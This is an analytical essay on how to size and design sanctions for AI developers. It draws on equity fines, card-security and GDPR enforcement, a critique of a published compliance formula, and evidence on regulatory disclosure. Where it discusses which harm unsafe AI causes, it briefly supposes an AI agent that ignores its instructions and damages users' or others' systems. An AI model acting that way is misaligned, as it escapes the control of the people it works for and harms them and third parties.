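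Even large firms can be judgment-proof when harms are catastrophic, as the example provider would be if its model caused €500 billion of damage. Large firms can also shield their assets from liability. Heyes describes US companies that moved environmentally risky work into separate subsidiaries with few assets, so that a disaster would bankrupt the subsidiary without affecting the parent. Courts sometimes hold the parent liable anyway, but Heyes found too few cases to predict when. A percentage cap applied only to a subsidiary's turnover would encourage AI companies to do the same.

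Governments can instead require firms to carry liability insurance or hold a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds drawbacks in both. Minimum asset requirements can shut out firms that could easily pay for the harm they are likely to cause, but not for the worst case. Insurance improves safety if insurers can observe how careful a firm is and set premiums accordingly. If they cannot, insurance reduces safety because the firm no longer risks its own assets. An insurer of AI models would therefore need to distinguish thorough safety testing from superficial testing.

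### Who bears the fine

When a company pays a fine, other people bear the cost. Coffee argues that it falls first on shareholders, whose shares lose value, and then on lenders, whose loans become riskier. If the fine is large enough to threaten the business, employees who had no part in the violation may lose their jobs. Where competition is weak, the company may raise prices, so that the customers the law was meant to protect end up paying.

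The managers who made the decision may lose very little when the firm is fined. Becker's condition treats the firm as a single decision-maker weighing costs and benefits, but Coffee argues that head offices often set profit targets and leave middle managers to work out how to meet them. If an illegal shortcut carries a 40% risk of conviction for the company, which is more than the company would accept, but obeying the law carries a 50% risk that the manager will miss the target and lose their job, the manager may well take the shortcut. Coffee also cites role-playing experiments in which businesspeople made riskier decisions in small groups than they did alone, perhaps because groups are more optimistic.

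Economists who disagree with Coffee argue that a company facing a large enough fine will discipline its own managers. Coffee answers that managers can hide misconduct from their employer as well as from the state, and that a company has no reason to watch them closely if the law cannot impose an adequate fine. His account of middle managers fits a team that quietly drops a test to meet a deadline better than it fits the launch of a flagship model, which probably needs approval from senior executives, who have a larger stake in the company's fortunes.

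Judges know who ends up paying a corporate fine, which helps explain why they have often kept fines small. In the US case over electrical equipment price-fixing in the 1950s, each convicted corporation paid an average of $16,550. Between 1967 and 1970, the maximum fine for a US antitrust violation was $50,000 per count, yet the Justice Department asked for it in fewer than a third of the cases it won. Coffee expected a judge who threatened a very large fine to hear quickly from unions, newspapers and members of Congress about the jobs at risk. Very large penalties can also push innocent companies into settling. A firm with a 10% chance of losing a $30 million case faces an expected loss of $3 million, so settling for $2.5 million would save it money on average.

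### The equity fine

Coffee proposed taking the fine in shares. The court would work out the cash fine needed for deterrence and order the company to issue new shares of that value to a fund for victims of crime. A company with nine million shares that owed a tenth of its value would issue one million more. The fund would then own 10% of the company, and each existing shareholder's stake would shrink by a tenth. No cash would leave the business, so the fine would not force it to close plants or cut staff.

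This would put the cost on shareholders, who could press for better controls, and on executives paid in shares or options. Coffee also hoped that managers would fear the fund's block of shares, because a hostile bidder could buy it as a first step towards taking over the company and replacing them. Courts could also impose larger fines, because a company is usually worth much more than the cash it can raise.

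That last point applies to AI developers with high valuations and low revenue. If investors value a start-up at €10 billion and its turnover is €200 million, a fine of 3% of turnover is €6 million, while an equity fine of 5% of its shares would be worth about €500 million. But Coffee had listed companies in mind, whose market price before the indictment can be used to measure the fine. A private AI company's valuation may be based on its last funding round, and a hostile bidder cannot threaten founders who control the votes. An equity fine also doesn't help when the harm exceeds the value of the whole company, or when *p* is so low that the fine needed would exceed that value.

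### Evidence from paper mills and day-care centres

Firms respond to fines, sometimes strongly. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied water pollution from 217 large US pulp, paper and paperboard mills between 1988 and 1996. They examined how each mill's monthly compliance varied with the fines, inspections and other enforcement in its state over the previous two years. One additional fine cut the probability of a violation statewide by about two-thirds in the following year. The regulator's tougher reputation, which also deters neighbouring plants, accounted on its own for a 64% reduction in the first year and 27% in the second.

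The size of the fine mattered much less than whether the regulator imposed one at all. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by about 0.11%. If that relationship held for bigger changes, doubling a fine would cut violations by only about 7%. This fits the view that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, since other firms learn from a fine that the regulator is willing to act.

Shimshack and Ward also found no detectable effect from formal sanctions with no direct monetary cost, such as administrative orders and notices of noncompliance. This is evidence against relying mainly on warning letters, though the sanctions studied did not include suspending a permit or publicising a violation to customers. The mills also differ from AI companies in ways that make fines more effective. They had to report their discharges every month, and employees who falsified the reports risked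 prison. An AI regulator has no comparable monthly measurement of whether a model is safe. Only a little over 2% of mills broke the rules in any given month, so the two-thirds reduction started from a low level.

The best-known evidence against fines is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of how often parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parent was at least ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those centres rose from about 8 a week per centre to an average of about 16 while the fine was in force. There was no similar rise at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, lateness stayed high.

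Becker's condition can explain why such a small fine failed to stop parents being late, but not why more of them came late. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence of being late was 10 shekels. Before the fine, they did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have excluded their child. Removing the fine did not bring that uncertainty back.

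Gneezy and Rustichini's day-care study does not show that fines on companies backfire. The fine was tiny, detection was certain, and Gneezy and Rustichini thought a very large fine would have stopped the lateness. A French city that later fined late parents at its day-care centres did not get the same result. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude the child as a last resort. Parents in the original study may also have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, then felt that paying settled the matter. A corporation feels no guilt, although its managers might.

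The two studies are compatible because the mills learned from a fine that the regulator was stricter than they had thought, while the parents learned that the day-care centre was more lenient than they had feared. A first fine against an AI provider could have either effect. If companies expected regulators to do nothing, even a moderate fine would make them more careful. If they feared losing access to a market but were fined only a few hours of revenue, they would learn that they could afford to break the rule.

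### Proposals for sizing AI fines

Most proposals for AI base fines on turnover. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) proposes that developers register their most advanced models with national governments before deployment, and that those who fail to do so be fined a percentage of annual turnover. But the fine is secondary to the paper's main sanction, a ban on other businesses using unregistered models. A developer would lose those customers for as long as it stayed off the register. No statutory maximum limits that loss, and an unregistered model on public sale is fairly easy to notice, so *p* should be high.

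Another proposal, for British legislation, ties the maximum fine to the cost of the computing power used to train the company's largest model, even if unreleased. This avoids two problems with turnover. Some AI developers spend heavily before they earn much, and others belong to groups like Google, whose revenue comes mostly from other businesses. For the start-up with €500 million in turnover, a €1 billion training run would raise the maximum fine from €15 million to €1 billion. If the example provider's largest run cost €2 billion, the fine could deter the €300 million violation at any probability above 0.15, instead of 0.25.

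However, the training bill doesn't show how much money a company has left. A start-up that has spent its investors' money on computing power may be unable to pay a fine of the same size, which brings back the deterrence trap unless the regulator can take shares. The regulator would also need reliable figures for the computing power each company used. Some dangerous models, such as specialised tools for designing biological agents, are cheap to train, so a maximum based on training costs would be lowest for some of the models for which deterrence matters most. The British proposal would use total turnover for those tools, but that would do little to deter a small developer with few sales.

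## What the comparison of card security and data protection shows

Proposals for larger AI fines assume that companies comply more when they have more to lose. Park and Hastings compared four sets of data-security rules whose maximum fines differ widely, which offers one way to check this assumption. They found the lowest compliance under the rules with the smallest fines, but recommended public disclosure and an independent supervisor for those rules rather than higher fines. If the comparison is sound, it could support using disclosure before fines against AI companies too.

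### How the card industry enforces its own standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) has the smallest fines of the rules compared. It covers any business that stores, processes or transmits card details, and has twelve main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over the internet and testing networks regularly. PCI DSS is not a law. Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard enforce it through contracts, and the body that writes it has no role in enforcement, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*.

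Card companies enforce their security standard through acquiring banks, which handle merchants' card payments. If a merchant breaks the standard, the card company charges the bank. Under Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data*, the bank must pay and may not present the charge as one that Visa imposed on the merchant. The bank can then recover the money from the merchant under their contract.

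Park and Hastings cite industry reports of penalties between $5,000 and $100,000 a month. For the largest merchants, the scale published in Mastercard's *SPME Manual* allows up to $25,000 for the first violation in a calendar year, $50,000 for the second, $100,000 for the third and $200,000 for the fourth. A merchant with the example provider's revenue would earn $200,000 in less than three minutes.

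Other sanctions don't involve money. A merchant with more than six million Mastercard transactions a year needs an annual assessment by an approved assessor, while many smaller ones only fill in a questionnaire. Mastercard can move any merchant that suffers a breach into the group that needs the assessment. Merchants that adopt safer technology can be exempted from annual checks, but not within three years of a breach. This resembles Harrington's model, in which firms work their way back to lighter treatment. Mastercard can also remove a payment processor from its published list of compliant companies, or end a merchant's right to take cards.

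The card industry therefore has most of the parts of an enforcement pyramid, including escalating fines, closer supervision, a form of public disclosure and something close to a licence that can be revoked. Two breaches show how the upper levels have worked.

### CardSystems and Heartland

CardSystems Solutions processed about $15 billion of card purchases a year for more than 119,000 small and mid-size American merchants. In 2005 the card companies learned that an intruder had copied card data from CardSystems' computers. The breach exposed about 40 million accounts, and the intruder took the details of roughly 200,000. At a congressional hearing that July, a Visa executive testified that CardSystems had knowingly kept data from the cards' magnetic stripes, which Visa's rules forbade (House Committee on Financial Services, *Credit Card Data Processing*, 2006).

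Visa and American Express decided to stop working with CardSystems, while Mastercard gave it until the end of August to fix its security. Mastercard's chief risk officer thought cutting CardSystems off was unwarranted because it had corrected the faults behind the breach, according to ATM Marketplace's *Fallout from CardSystems breach continues* (2005). Visa's spokeswoman replied that Visa could not overlook the harm already done. Mastercard was considering whether CardSystems was still dangerous, which is the test for incapacitation, while Visa's reasoning was closer to punishment.

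CardSystems' chief executive told Congress that the company faced "imminent extinction", eWeek's *CardSystems to Congress* reported. But about 105,000 of its merchants used the same bank, and a lawyer specialising in the industry expected that moving them all to other processors within months would be very difficult. Visa postponed its cut-off date for CardSystems from 31 October 2005 to 31 January 2006 to help a planned sale of the business, according to Fox News' *Visa USA Delays Plan to Cut Ties With CardSystems Amid Merger*.

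Pay By Touch bought CardSystems' assets in December 2005 and kept serving the same merchants. Both companies then settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC required a full security programme and an independent audit every two years for 20 years, and did not mention a fine when it announced the settlement. The threat of losing Visa's business was severe enough to end CardSystems as an independent company, but its customers kept their service. For an AI provider, a forced sale might similarly punish the owners without shutting down the product.

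At the hearing, Representative Rick Renzi, whose state stood to lose about 100 jobs, worried that destroying a company that had come forward would discourage others from doing so. But accounts differed on who had discovered the breach. Another member of Congress credited CardSystems, while Mastercard's witness testified that Mastercard and several banks had noticed a pattern of fraud and traced it to the company.

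Heartland Payment Systems, the sixth-largest US card processor, announced a breach in January 2009. Malicious software had collected card data as it moved through Heartland's systems, at a stage where the industry's rules did not require encryption. According to Heartland's *Form 10-K*, outside assessors had confirmed every year, most recently in April 2008, that the company complied with PCI DSS.

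Visa nevertheless concluded that Heartland had broken its rules. It removed the company from its list of compliant processors, planned to fine Heartland's banks and said it would put the company on probation for two years once it was certified again. Visa could disconnect Heartland from its network if the company broke the terms of its probation. Heartland passed a new assessment on 30 April and soon returned to the lists. Its chief executive told investors that rivals had meanwhile told merchants they would be fined $10,000 a day for staying with Heartland. Visa denied that merchants could be fined for staying, according to iTnews' *Heartland again PCI compliant*.

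Heartland's transaction volume in the first quarter of 2009 cannot show whether delisting drives customers away, because Visa delisted the company only in March and the total included a processing business it had recently bought. Volume was $15.5 billion, up 17.4% (about $2.3 billion) on a year earlier, which Electronic Payments International took as a sign that Heartland had escaped with less damage than expected. But the business Heartland bought in May 2008 handled $16.7 billion over that year, or about $4 billion a quarter. That is more than the total increase, so Heartland's original business may well have shrunk.

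The largest known cost was compensation. Under a settlement that Visa (2010) announced, Heartland agreed to pay up to $59.22 million to banks that had issued the affected cards. Visa credited the fines it had already collected towards a total of $60 million, which implies that those fines came to about $780,000. Heartland lost $51.8 million in 2009 and made a profit of $34.5 million in 2010, according to its *2010 Annual Report*. A regulator that looked only at the fines would have greatly underestimated what the breach cost the company.

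### Fines and bans under the GDPR

Public authorities enforce the GDPR. Every EU country has a data protection authority that is independent of the government, and the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Article 58 lets these authorities issue warnings, order a company to comply by a deadline, ban it from processing personal data temporarily or permanently, and suspend data transfers to other countries.

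Article 83 sets two levels of fine. The lower level has a maximum of 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher, and covers many of a company's organisational duties. The upper level, with a maximum of 4%, covers breaches of the law's basic principles and of people's rights over their data. It also covers disobeying an authority's order, so a company that ignores a ban can be fined. An authority can impose a ban with or without a fine, and does not have to try a fine first.

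Few online services can run without personal data, so a ban on processing it is a form of licence action. The example provider's largest possible GDPR fine is €1.6 billion, and a ban that stopped its EU sales would cost it that much in just under five months.

Authorities have used these powers unevenly. *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025) counts 2,208 fines in the law's first three years, more than half of them from Germany, Spain and Italy. Seven authorities imposed fewer than ten each, including those of Ireland and Luxembourg, where many large American technology companies have their European headquarters. In 2022, 77% of authorities considered their budgets too small. Cases can also take years. Ireland opened one inquiry into Meta in April 2019 and fined the company €91 million in September 2024. The law doesn't require authorities to publish their decisions,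 and Luxembourg's professional secrecy rules limit what its authority can release.

Fines have also been well below their limits. Park and Hastings calculate that Meta's record €1.2 billion fine was 0.96% of its 2023 revenue, about a quarter of the 4% maximum.

Meta's dispute over personalised advertising allows a rough comparison between a fine and a ban. Shortly before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Meta changed its terms of service so that it could treat personalised advertising as part of its contract with users and not have to ask for their consent. Ireland's data protection authority at first accepted this. Other authorities objected, the board that coordinates them overruled Ireland, and in January 2023 Ireland fined Meta €390 million. Meta then switched to another legal justification that also did not require consent.

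In July 2023 Norway's authority temporarily banned the practice, with a daily fine if Meta disobeyed. In October the European board ordered a ban across the European Economic Area, and within days Meta announced that users could either consent to personalised advertising or pay for a version without it. Critics disputed whether that choice was fair, but Meta had changed its product and not just its legal argument. Meta had also been under pressure from the EU's highest court, which rejected its second justification in July, and had announced in August that it intended to ask for consent. The case suggests that a ban can change the conduct of a company that has absorbed a fine, though it is unclear how much of the change was due to the ban.

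The €1.2 billion fine against Meta is even less useful. It came with an order to stop sending European users' data to the United States, but a new EU-US agreement took effect before the deadline, so Meta never had to stop.

### Where the four compliance rates come from

Park and Hastings compared PCI DSS and the GDPR with HIPAA, the US health-data law, and NIS2, an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services. They calculated the largest possible penalty for a company with Meta's 2023 revenue of $134.9 billion and reported it alongside a "success rate" for each framework.

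| Framework | Largest penalty | Share of revenue | Success rate | Basis of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | $1.2 million | 0.00089% | 32% | Organisations meeting every requirement |
| HIPAA | $8.4 million | 0.0062% | 92% | Number of penalty cases |
| NIS2 | $2.7 billion | 2% | 70% | Countries expected to have passed the necessary laws |
| GDPR | $5.4 billion | 4% | 87% | Number of penalty cases |

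The last column shows the main problem, which is that the four rates do not measure the same thing.

The PCI DSS rate is the only one based on checks of what organisations did, and the test is very strict because an organisation fails if it is missing a single control. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) measures the share of organisations that met every requirement at an interim assessment, several months before the final annual one. In 2023 that share fell to 14.3%, yet even for the worst-met of the twelve requirements, only 9.1% of controls were missing.

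The sample also seems to have been small. Verizon's 2022 percentages for individual requirements match whole numbers out of 34, which suggests that the headline figure of 32.4% represents 11 of 34 organisations. By contrast, Visa once reported that 97% of the roughly 450 largest US merchants had shown that they complied, according to Digital Transactions. That figure covers different firms at a different time and counts annual validation, which CardSystems and Heartland had passed before their breaches. Neither number is a reliable estimate of how secure merchants are.

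For HIPAA and the GDPR, Park and Hastings had no direct measure of compliance, so they used this formula:

success rate = 1 − (penalty cases ÷ organisations) × 10,000

The comparison's 2022 figure for the GDPR is about 87%. It comes from dividing 493 penalty cases by 36,715,077 organisations (about 0.0000134), multiplying by 10,000 (0.134), and subtracting the result from 1 (0.866).

Park and Hastings explain the multiplier as a common way to make rare events easier to read, and it does turn the penalty rate into 0.134 cases per 10,000 organisations. But they then subtract this number from 1 as if it were the share of organisations breaking the law. There is no basis for treating it as that share, and the choice of 10,000 determines the result.

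| Multiplier | GDPR "success rate", 2022 | HIPAA "success rate", 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 87% | 92% |
| 100,000 | −34% | 20% |

The HIPAA column uses 22 cases and 2.75 million organisations, the middle of Park and Hastings' estimate. Without a multiplier, both rates would be above 99.99%. They would accurately be the share of organisations that were not penalised that year, but readers could infer almost nothing about compliance from them.

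The formula also gives regulators higher scores for issuing fewer fines. A regulator that never fined anybody would score 100%, and one that doubled its number of fines would appear to have made compliance worse. Zhou's counts of fines and Park and Hastings' totals of companies give Germany an average score of about 36% over the GDPR's first three years and Ireland about 92% or more. Yet critics accuse Ireland of holding up enforcement. HIPAA's score rose from 92% to about 95% in 2023 only because the number of penalty cases fell from 22 to 13.

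The data also contain smaller errors. The monthly GDPR cases listed for 2022 add up to 536, not 493, and the total for the "27 EU member states" includes companies in Türkiye, Serbia, North Macedonia and Iceland. Correcting both lowers the rate from 87% to 84%, a much smaller change than a different multiplier would make.

The same paper has better evidence on GDPR compliance. The software company Talend surveyed businesses on whether they could answer people's requests for their own data within the legal limit of one month. Only 30% could in 2018 and 42% in 2019. Park and Hastings treat these as early figures that later improved, but they support this with surveys of business leaders' opinions rather than companies' conduct, in which 90% to 92% agreed that companies should respect online privacy.

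The NIS2 figure measures how quickly parliaments passed laws, so it is not a measure of companies' conduct either, and fines on companies can hardly have affected it. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by October 2024. Four of the 27 had done so at first and eight by May 2025, and the 70% is a projection that 19 would do so by the end of that year.

### What four cases can show

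Even if the success rates were reliable, four frameworks would be too few to separate the effects of fines, disclosure and licence action. If the four rates were assigned to the frameworks at random, 9 of the 24 possible orders would match the size of the fines at least as well as the actual order does. HIPAA has the highest success rate but the second-lowest maximum fine. Park and Hastings suggest that its other sanctions, which include publicity, prison and the loss of a professional licence, may explain this. Because HIPAA has all three, the comparison cannot show which of them matters. The threat of losing a doctor's licence also falls on a person, so it may deter quite differently from an order against a company.

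Park and Hastings also list only a monetary penalty for PCI DSS, but Mastercard's rules and the two breach cases show that card companies can delist a processor or cut off a merchant. PCI DSS, the framework with the lowest rate, therefore has both disclosure and licence action, at least on paper. This undermines the claim that frameworks with several kinds of sanction do better, though it does not show that those sanctions fail, because the card companies may seldom use them.

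PCI DSS compliance has also varied widely over time. In the Verizon report published in 2018, 52.5% of organisations had kept up every requirement at the interim assessment. The share was 43.4% in 2020 and 14.3% in 2023. Park and Hastings attribute the last drop to organisations preparing for a new version of the standard, a cause unrelated to penalties. If such changes can move the rate this far within one framework, a gap between two frameworks is weak evidence about their sanctions.

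Help Net Security's *Weak enforcement keeps PCI DSS compliance low* repeated the success rates without questioning how Park and Hastings had calculated them. The rates are not reliable evidence that disclosure or licence action works better than fines, or that higher fines work.

### Banks that police their own customers

The strongest part of Park and Hastings' argument is about the acquiring bank's conflict of interest, and it does not depend on the success rates. The bank is supposed to check that merchants follow PCI DSS, but it also earns money from their card payments, and a merchant can leave a strict bank for another. Suppose a retailer brings a bank $2 million a year in profit and Mastercard charges the bank $25,000 for the retailer's first violation. Even if the bank could not pass on the charge, paying it would be better than losing the retailer.

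Card companies have tried to give banks a reason to care about their merchants' compliance. Visa holds banks responsible for it, and may waive its charges if investigators find that no violation occurred before or during a breach. Mastercard requires banks to report on their larger merchants twice a year. These measures help only if the charges are large compared with the bank's profit from the merchant, and for large merchants the published amounts are small. The card companies also have their own commercial interests, since they earn more when more merchants take cards.

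Assessors have a similar conflict when the company they check also pays them. CardSystems and Heartland were breached after assessors had certified them. Certification can fail for other reasons, as it did at Heartland, where attackers exploited a gap in the standard itself. Still, Mastercard recommends changing assessors regularly. At the 2005 hearing, Representative Luis Gutierrez suggested going further by placing examiners permanently on site, as regulators do at the largest banks.

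The same problem could arise in AI. Advanced models need large amounts of rented computing power, so a government might ask cloud companies to cut off developers that break safety rules. But those developers are among the cloud companies' biggest customers, and some cloud companies own shares in them. A developer that hires its own safety evaluators creates a conflict like the one between merchants and assessors. Intermediaries can still supply information and carry out orders, but whoever decides to punish a developer should not lose money by doing so.

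Park and Hastings therefore recommend an independent authority to monitor violations and decide which ones to publish. But a public authority can have difficulties too. Under the GDPR, companies can influence which authority leads on their cases by choosing where to put their European headquarters, and a small country's regulator may have far fewer resources than the companies it supervises. An authority that doesn't depend on the firm's revenue has one less obstacle to enforcement, but it also needs enough money and staff.

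### Would higher fines drive companies away?

Park and Hastings prefer disclosure to higher fines partly because they fear that merchants would stop taking cards if penalties rose too far. The risk is probably greatest for small shops that sell little by card. Most large retailers could not afford to stop, since cards account for 57% of US retail transactions, according to a figure the paper cites. A merchant that stopped taking cards would also stop collecting the data that the standard protects.

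Disclosure might not avoid the problem. It works by driving away a merchant's customers, and a loss large enough to change the merchant's behaviour could also make it stop accepting cards. Customers, rather than the bank, would decide how much the merchant loses, and their reaction may have little to do with how serious the violation was.

The closest AI counterpart is a provider that leaves a country to avoid its fines. Leaving the EU would cost the example provider €4 billion a year in profit, so it would make sense only if the provider expected more than three fines of €1.2 billion every year, or very high compliance costs. The provider is more likely to launch some products later in the EU or leave out certain features, which is what the regulator wants if the missing product is an unsafe model.

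A small provider might leave the EU market, since a start-up that makes €2 million a year there could lose more than seven years of profit to a single €15 million fine. A deployer that fears a penalty for using an AI system badly, such as a hospital, might go back to doing the work by hand, or its staff might quietly use a model that nobody supervises. Unsupervised use would be worse than a merchant returning to cash, because the risk would remain and the regulator could no longer see it.

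## Public disclosure as a sanction

Park and Hastings preferred publishing violations of the card-security standard to raising the fines, and Japan's AI law relies on publicity without fines. Unlike a fine, publicity costs a firm money only if customers, investors, staff or insurers respond, so its effect depends on people the regulator does not control.

### From publication to better conduct

Disclosure changes a firm's conduct in four steps, and each can fail.

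1. The regulator publishes a finding. It has to be accurate, and specific enough for outsiders to understand. "The provider released a model that its own tests had shown could help with cyberattacks" tells a customer more than "the provider breached its documentation duties".
2. An audience learns something new. If customers already knew about the problem, publication adds only the regulator's authority.
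3. The audience reacts in a way that costs the firm something. People have to care about the violation and be able to act on it. Customers need another supplier, for example, and staff need bargaining power or another employer.
4. The firm changes its conduct. Managers have to connect the loss with the violation and expect outsiders to notice an improvement. A firm that cannot show it has improved has less reason to try.

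Publicity can also influence firms that the regulator has not named but that fear being named. The strongest evidence that disclosure works concerns its effect on these firms.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, adopted a common rule for publicising violations, a practice its head called "regulation by shaming". If an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, officials would normally send a press release to local newspapers and trade journals.

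The rule created a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but its name is much more likely to appear in the newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compares workplaces on either side of the cutoff to estimate how publicity about one workplace affected others. OSHA had not told employers about the cutoff, so they had no reason to bargain for a penalty just below it.

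A draft of the study, Johnson (2017), sets out the calculation. Officials did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Workplaces in the same sector and within 5 km of a firm just above the cutoff had 0.45 fewer violations at later inspections than those near a firm just below it. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of a press release, about 1.7 fewer violations, which is a 73% reduction from the average of 2.36 without one. The improvement lasted for at least three years, and serious accidents also became less common.

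The effect of an OSHA press release weakens with distance, falling to about 36% within 10 km and 30% within 50 km, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Even so, Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The draft had put the figure at 40 or more, counting only neighbours within 5 km.

Johnson concluded that employers improved safety because they feared their workers, who could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Johnson found two reasons to doubt that the press release worked by reminding managers that OSHA inspects and fines. Workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong. Other kinds of violation also fell at least as much as those the press release described, which would be surprising if managers were learning what inspectors cared about. In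 a 2022 presentation by Johnson, the effect was also larger where local newspapers were strong.

Johnson's study is good evidence that disclosure can work, but OSHA had also fined the workplaces it publicised. Firms on both sides of the cutoff paid roughly the same amount, so Johnson measured what publicity adds to a fine. A regulator that wants to publish first and fine later needs to know what publicity does alone, which the study cannot show. The workers who put pressure on employers were also protecting themselves from injury. An AI company's researchers may have as much bargaining power if rivals want to hire them, but they would often be using it to protect strangers.

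### What share prices show

Researchers can measure investors' reaction to a violation from the firm's share price. Part of any fall reflects the fine and compensation the firm must pay. Economists treat the rest as a reputational loss, meaning investors expect customers, suppliers or lenders to offer the firm worse terms.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) studied 40 announcements by British financial regulators between 2001 and January 2011. It compared each firm's share price over three days with the price predicted from its usual relationship to the market. Britain suited this method because regulators normally kept an investigation secret until they had set the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the penalty on the same day. The study excluded cases where the news had leaked.

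| Average, as a share of the firm's market value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to third parties (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None detected |

The customer and investor cases included selling unsuitable products and telling the market important news too late. The third-party cases included weak controls against money laundering and trading to manipulate prices. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss averaged 1.41% of market value, about nine times the average fine, or about five times the fine and compensation together. With only 14 third-party cases, the study could have missed a small loss in that group, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

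American studies of other kinds of misconduct suggest the same. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that companies caught misreporting their finances, and so misleading their own investors, suffered reputational losses more than 7.5 times their legal penalties. For environmental violations, which mostly harm people outside the firm, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties. Their sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

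Markets therefore seem to punish a firm for harming the people it deals with but largely ignore harm to third parties. In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for third-party harm, because the market adds no penalty of its own.

Armour and colleagues also found that larger firms lost a smaller share of their value, perhaps because investors already knew more about them. This result disappeared in some versions of the analysis. If it holds, disclosure would deter very large AI companies less than the averages suggest.

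### Which harm unsafe AI causes

Unsafe AI can harm the provider's own customers, for example by giving them dangerous medical advice or deleting their files. It can also harm people who may never have dealt with the provider, such as when it helps a criminal shut down a hospital's network or design a biological weapon.

If investors valued the example provider at €200 billion, a reputational loss of 2.31% would cost its shareholders €4.6 billion, nearly four times the maximum fine of €1.2 billion. But if the violation endangered only strangers, the British results suggest there would be no measurable reputational loss, so nearly all the deterrence would have to come from the fine or licence action. Some customers might prefer the unsafe model if it refused fewer of their requests.

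Disclosure looks weakest against catastrophic misuse, where regulators most need deterrence. But a single fault can threaten both users and other people. An AI agent that ignores its instructions might damage the user's own systems or somebody else's, and users would have a reason to react if a regulator explained the risk to their own systems.

Customers can also punish harm to strangers if it is severe and visible enough. Johnson cites research showing that BP's sales and profit margins fell in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers and polluted the Gulf of Mexico. However, the disaster had already happened, while an AI regulator would often be publicising a risk. Drivers could also easily buy petrol from another company.

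### Effects on managers

Share prices do not measure whether managers feel ashamed. In *Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders*, Fisse and Braithwaite (1983) looked for effects such as shame in case studies of 17 transnational corporations that had faced publicity crises, relying mainly on interviews. The cases included Ford's Pinto car, asbestos at James Hardie Industries and a disaster at a BHP coal mine.

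Only a few of the crises hurt the companies financially. But executives described lost prestige, falling morale, distraction from their work and humiliation in the witness box, which they saw as reasons to reform. Every case led to some worthwhile reform, although many companies made only piecemeal changes. Only five cases ended in criminal convictions.

These findings suggest that publicity can influence a firm even when its customers and investors do not react. However, they come from companies with major scandals, whose executives have reasons to tell interviewers that they learned from the crisis. It is also hard to know which reforms would have happened anyway without a comparison to similar companies that escaped publicity. A regulator's criticism may bother an AI executive who is proud of the company's reputation for safety, but an executive who sees the regulator as an obstacle to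 progress may welcome it.

Fisse and Braithwaite thought that formal publicity would work better than leaving publicity to the press. They wanted courts to be able to order publication of an offence and require the company to disclose the reforms and disciplinary action that followed. Reporting on its reforms would also let the company show that it had improved. Fisse had earlier argued, in *The Use of Publicity as a Criminal Sanction Against Business Corporations*, that such orders should aim to lower a company's prestige and prompt government intervention, not to cost it money. On that view, disclosure can work even if the share-price studies find no effect.

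### Naming firms before a finding

A regulator that publishes sooner can be less sure that the firm did anything wrong. This became a political dispute in Britain. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which now supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets, normally named firms under investigation only in "exceptional circumstances". In February 2024 it proposed to name them whenever it judged this to be in the public interest. The proposal would have given firms one business day's notice, according to the law firm CMS's *Regulator retreat*.

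The industry objected almost unanimously. Critics argued that early disclosure could damage the reputation of firms that had done nothing wrong (Accountancy Age, *FCA abandons plan to ‘name and shame’ more firms under investigation*, 2025). In November 2024 the FCA softened the plan in *CP24/2, Part 2* (FCA, 2024), making the effect on a firm central to the decision to name it and extending the notice period to ten days. The industry was still dissatisfied, and on 12 March 2025 the FCA dropped the proposal, citing a lack of consensus. Lord Forsyth, who chaired a parliamentary committee that had examined the plan, called the consultation "an abject failure", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

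The FCA never carried out the plan, so its retreat is evidence of how strongly firms resist early naming, but not of how much harm it does. Armour and colleagues' results give some reason to take the firms' fears seriously. If investors lower a company's value by 2% when a regulator confirms that it harmed customers, they may also lower it when an investigation begins, and the company would bear that loss until the regulator cleared it.

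The FCA's final policy, *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2025), kept the old test but allowed announcements in three more situations (summarised by CMS). The FCA may announce an investigation into suspected unauthorised or unregulated activity if this would warn consumers or help the investigation. It may confirm an investigation that the firm or a public body has already revealed. It may also describe an investigation without naming the firm.

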